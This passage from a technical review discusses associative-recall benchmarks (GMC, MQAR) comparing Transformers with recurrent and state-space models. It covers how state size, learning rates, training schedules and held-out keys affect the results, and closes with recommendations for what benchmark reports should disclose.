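Every token in Gaussian Match-and-Copy (GMC) is a new random vector, so models can't rely on memorised keys. Gonon and colleagues used GMC to compare two Transformers with S4 (an early state-space model), H3, Hyena and the GRU, a recurrent network from 2014. The models had 2.5 to 3.1 million parameters and needed similar amounts of computation. They were tested in an easy setting, with eight context tokens of 16 numbers each and a strong correlation between query and match.

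Both Transformers reached an error of about 0.01, the noise floor, within 2,000 steps. None of the other models did, even in 20,000 steps. That is ten times the Transformers' budget, although Gonon and colleagues describe it as 30 times more training. The factor of 30 comes from S4, which took over 12,000 steps to reach an error of 0.05, while one of the Transformers needed fewer than 400.

The errors look less dramatic when translated into wrong answers. Returning the wrong successor costs a squared error of about 2, so an average excess of 0.04 could come from a wrong choice in 2% of sequences:

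| Model | Layers | Final error | Wrong choices that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 2 | about 0.01 | almost none |
| S4 | 8 | about 0.05 | 2% |
| H3 | 6 | above 0.1 | at least 4.5% |
| Hyena | 5 | above 0.1 | at least 4.5% |
| GRU | 10 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 10% to 20% |

(The models may instead choose correctly and reproduce the vector imprecisely. The last column only puts the errors on a familiar scale.)

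Even the GRU gets below 0.87 on this task, which no strategy that ignores the query can do, so it must be using the query to find the match. The comparison therefore shows that these architectures do match vectors, but less precisely than Transformers do after the same training. It is not evidence of what an H3 model learned from letters and digits in an earlier experiment.

The ranking within the group is also odd, because S4 did better than H3 on GMC, whereas H3 had clearly beaten S4D, a simplified version of S4, on the original associative-recall task. H3 may have relied on a small set of keys in the original task. It may also be harder to train on GMC, or the two extra layers may have helped S4.

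### Limited state

Lindqvist and Orvieto found that, with MQAR's vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, linear-attention models retrieved about one pair for every 32 numbers in their state, across a wide range of parameter counts. Accuracy declined smoothly as they added pairs. From these results they predicted that one layer of their language models, with a state of about 130,000 numbers, could retrieve roughly 3,600 pairs. A DeltaNet layer of this size, trained on sequences with 4,096 pairs, retrieved 3,442.

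Differences between architectures can disappear when the models have enough state. Boesch and Wee found large differences among recurrent models at a width of 32, but at 128 every model solved every setting of their MQAR task. A ranking at width 32 therefore reflects how efficiently the models use a small memory.

Limited state is a good explanation for many failures on MQAR, where a model may have to fit 64 pairs into its state. It doesn't explain failures on GMC well, because the eight context tokens there contain only 128 numbers, while the GRU's state holds 208 numbers in each of its ten layers and S4's holds about 12,000 in each of its eight.

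### Learning rates and slow optimisation

Better tuning removes some of the differences between architectures, but not all. Arora and colleagues tried four learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.01 for each architecture. Okpekpe and Orvieto searched a finer grid in a study of more than 3,000 runs and found that the rates that work for Mamba can fall between those four. With a suitable rate, Mamba solved MQAR on sequences much longer than its width. Hyena also improved, but it still did clearly worse than attention at small widths.

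The GMC comparison is open to the same objection, because Gonon and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for every model. They did try deeper and wider versions of the weaker architectures, up to 15 layers and a width of 512, and none closed the gap. But if a model learns only within a narrow range of learning rates, making it deeper or wider at one fixed rate may not help.

A Transformer can fail for the same kind of reason. Hejabi, Dehghani and Piray (2026), in *Voltic*, trained ten models on MQAR with three showings of each pair. In the standard version, where nothing changes between showings, seven models scored above 99.8%, so the test no longer separates them. The team then made three harder versions, in which values change during the sequence, some showings are wrong, or both. These are some of the average accuracies over five runs, in percent:

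| Model | Standard | Changing values | Wrong showings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltic-Q (the team's own design) | 100.0 | 99.5 | 87.6 | 72.9 |
| xLSTM, a recurrent model | 99.95 | 86.4 | 84.5 | 66.8 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 100.0 | 48.8 | 84.1 | 70.9 |
| Transformer | 99.98 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Mamba-3 | 11.7 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

The Transformer recovered much of its accuracy on all three harder versions when it first trained, within the same total budget, on a simpler task that showed each pair only once. Hejabi and colleagues conclude that it had failed because of optimisation, not capacity. The table therefore doesn't show that attention is unable to recall a value that has changed. The same caution should apply to Mamba-3, which scored 11.7% on the standard version under the shared training recipe.

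The shortcut score helps recognise such failures. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a Transformer scored 100% on recall with 16 pairs, Mamba 97.8% and an LSTM, an older recurrent network, 0.5%. Copying any value from the context would have scored over 6%. The LSTM hadn't learned even that, so its result is weak evidence about whether it could match keys.

Boesch and Wee saw the same pattern in their distractor task. Recurrent models scored under 2% with only four pairs, far below the score for guessing among the four values. Lack of memory can't be the reason, since the models could store 32 pairs. Adding more queries per sequence fixed one run in ten. Varying the distance between the pairs and the query during training fixed seven in ten, with no change to the architecture.

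Sometimes the result depends on when training stops. Accuracy on MQAR tends to stay low for a long time and then rise suddenly. *Your Query Is My Key* (Sidharth SS, 2026) compares ordinary attention with a version that has half as many query and key parameters. Accuracy jumped after 1,632 steps on average for the ordinary version and after 2,171 for the smaller one. A comparison stopped at 1,900 steps would often have shown the ordinary version succeeding and the smaller one failing. Sidharth SS therefore does not treat low accuracy after a fixed number of steps as evidence of what a model can represent.

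Training also affects the gap in ordinary text. During only the last fifth of training, Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated sentences within the context and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from a long context. These changes brought the linear models' loss on distant recalled tokens level with that of a standard attention model, but slightly worsened general prediction. The comparison is unequal because the attention model had ordinary training, but it shows that the linear models had recall capacity that ordinary training left unused.

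### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these results establishes how H3 passed its original tests. Retraining H3 on those tasks and testing it on held-out keys would be the direct way to find out.

The original data use only four keys, which gives a model very little from which to learn a general rule. By the idealised calculation used earlier, an unseen key's match in 32 dimensions would be about 11% as strong as a stored key's, so attention might fail as well. Before comparing architectures, the experimenter should therefore keep four keys in each sequence but draw them from pools of 4, 40, 400 and 4,000, so that the number of possible keys grows while the amount to remember stays the same. H3, S4D and attention should all train on the same data, each with a fine grid of learning rates and several seeds.

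If the experimenter then changes one thing at a time, the explanations predict different results:

| What limits the model | Held-out keys | More pairs per sequence | New distances between key and query | Better training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A memorised key set | falls to guessing | little change | little change | familiar keys improve, held-out keys don't |
| Matching at fixed distances | little change | little change | falls | little change |
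| Limited state | little change | falls gradually | little change | little change |
| Poor optimisation | low, as on familiar keys | low | low | rises |

Memorising the training keys would count against H3 as an architecture only if attention, trained on the same pool of keys, passed on held-out keys. If both failed, the cause would be the training data.

No published study appears to have run this test on the H3 tasks. The nearest result comes from much larger models. In *DreamingGoose*, Boesch, Wee and Stranzl (2026) converted pretrained Transformers into recurrent language models. Conversion removed the models' ability to recall within a sequence, and a gradual training schedule restored it. At 1.7 billion parameters, all three runs reached 94% to 99%. But Boesch and Wee report that every converted model that had learned the task fell to chance on ranges of the vocabulary held out from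 recall training. They conclude that each model had learned "a binding circuit over the symbols it trained on".

This is strong evidence that a recurrent model can score almost perfectly on recall while using a mechanism that works only on familiar tokens. It is not enough to compare architectures, because that would require giving a Transformer the same recall training. If the held-out ranges supplied the values as well as the keys, the failure could also be in copying.

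### What a benchmark report should disclose

Details that papers often leave to an appendix have changed published results by more than the usual difference between architectures:

| Detail | Effect on a published result |
|---|---|
| Learning rates tried | the official Mamba-2 code scores 87% at one rate and 95.5% at another (Boesch and Wee) |
| Width and depth | two Mamba models with 150 million parameters score 16% and 100% on a copying task, the better one being wider and half as deep (Okpekpe and Orvieto) |
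| Implementation | Mamba-2 scores 59% in a simple version and 87% with the official code, at equal state size (Boesch and Wee) |
| Training schedule | one run in ten succeeds, or seven in ten (Boesch and Wee) |

A report should give results for each learning rate and training curves for every model, including those expected to lose. Results for each learning rate are more useful than the best result alone because they show whether the best rate lies at the edge of the grid. Training curves show whether a model had stopped improving or had yet to make its jump in accuracy.

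Comparisons of architectures should report state sizes alongside parameter counts. Larson compared three models whose parameter counts differ by at most 2.8%, but reports that one recurrent model has 64 times as much state as the other. Larson also states the score for guessing and, before running the experiment, set the threshold for recall at three times that score. Any recall benchmark should include both figures, though passing a threshold of 9.4% only shows that a model recalls something.

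Averages over seeds can mislead when runs either succeed or fail outright. In the version of MQAR with changing values, Kimi Delta Attention averaged 48.8% with a standard error of 19.4 points, because it learned the task on some seeds and not on others. The number of successful runs and each run's score describe such results better than the mean.

A report comparing architectures should describe the data in as much detail as the models, including how many tokens can serve as keys, whether the same tokens can also be values, how many pairs each sequence contains, where the queries fall and how often each key appears in training. It should list the shortcut scores next to the accuracies, and give accuracy separately for familiar and held-out keys. If several models reach the ceiling, as seven of the ten did on standard MQAR, the report should treat those models as tied and rank them only on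 a harder version that each has been shown to learn under some training recipe.
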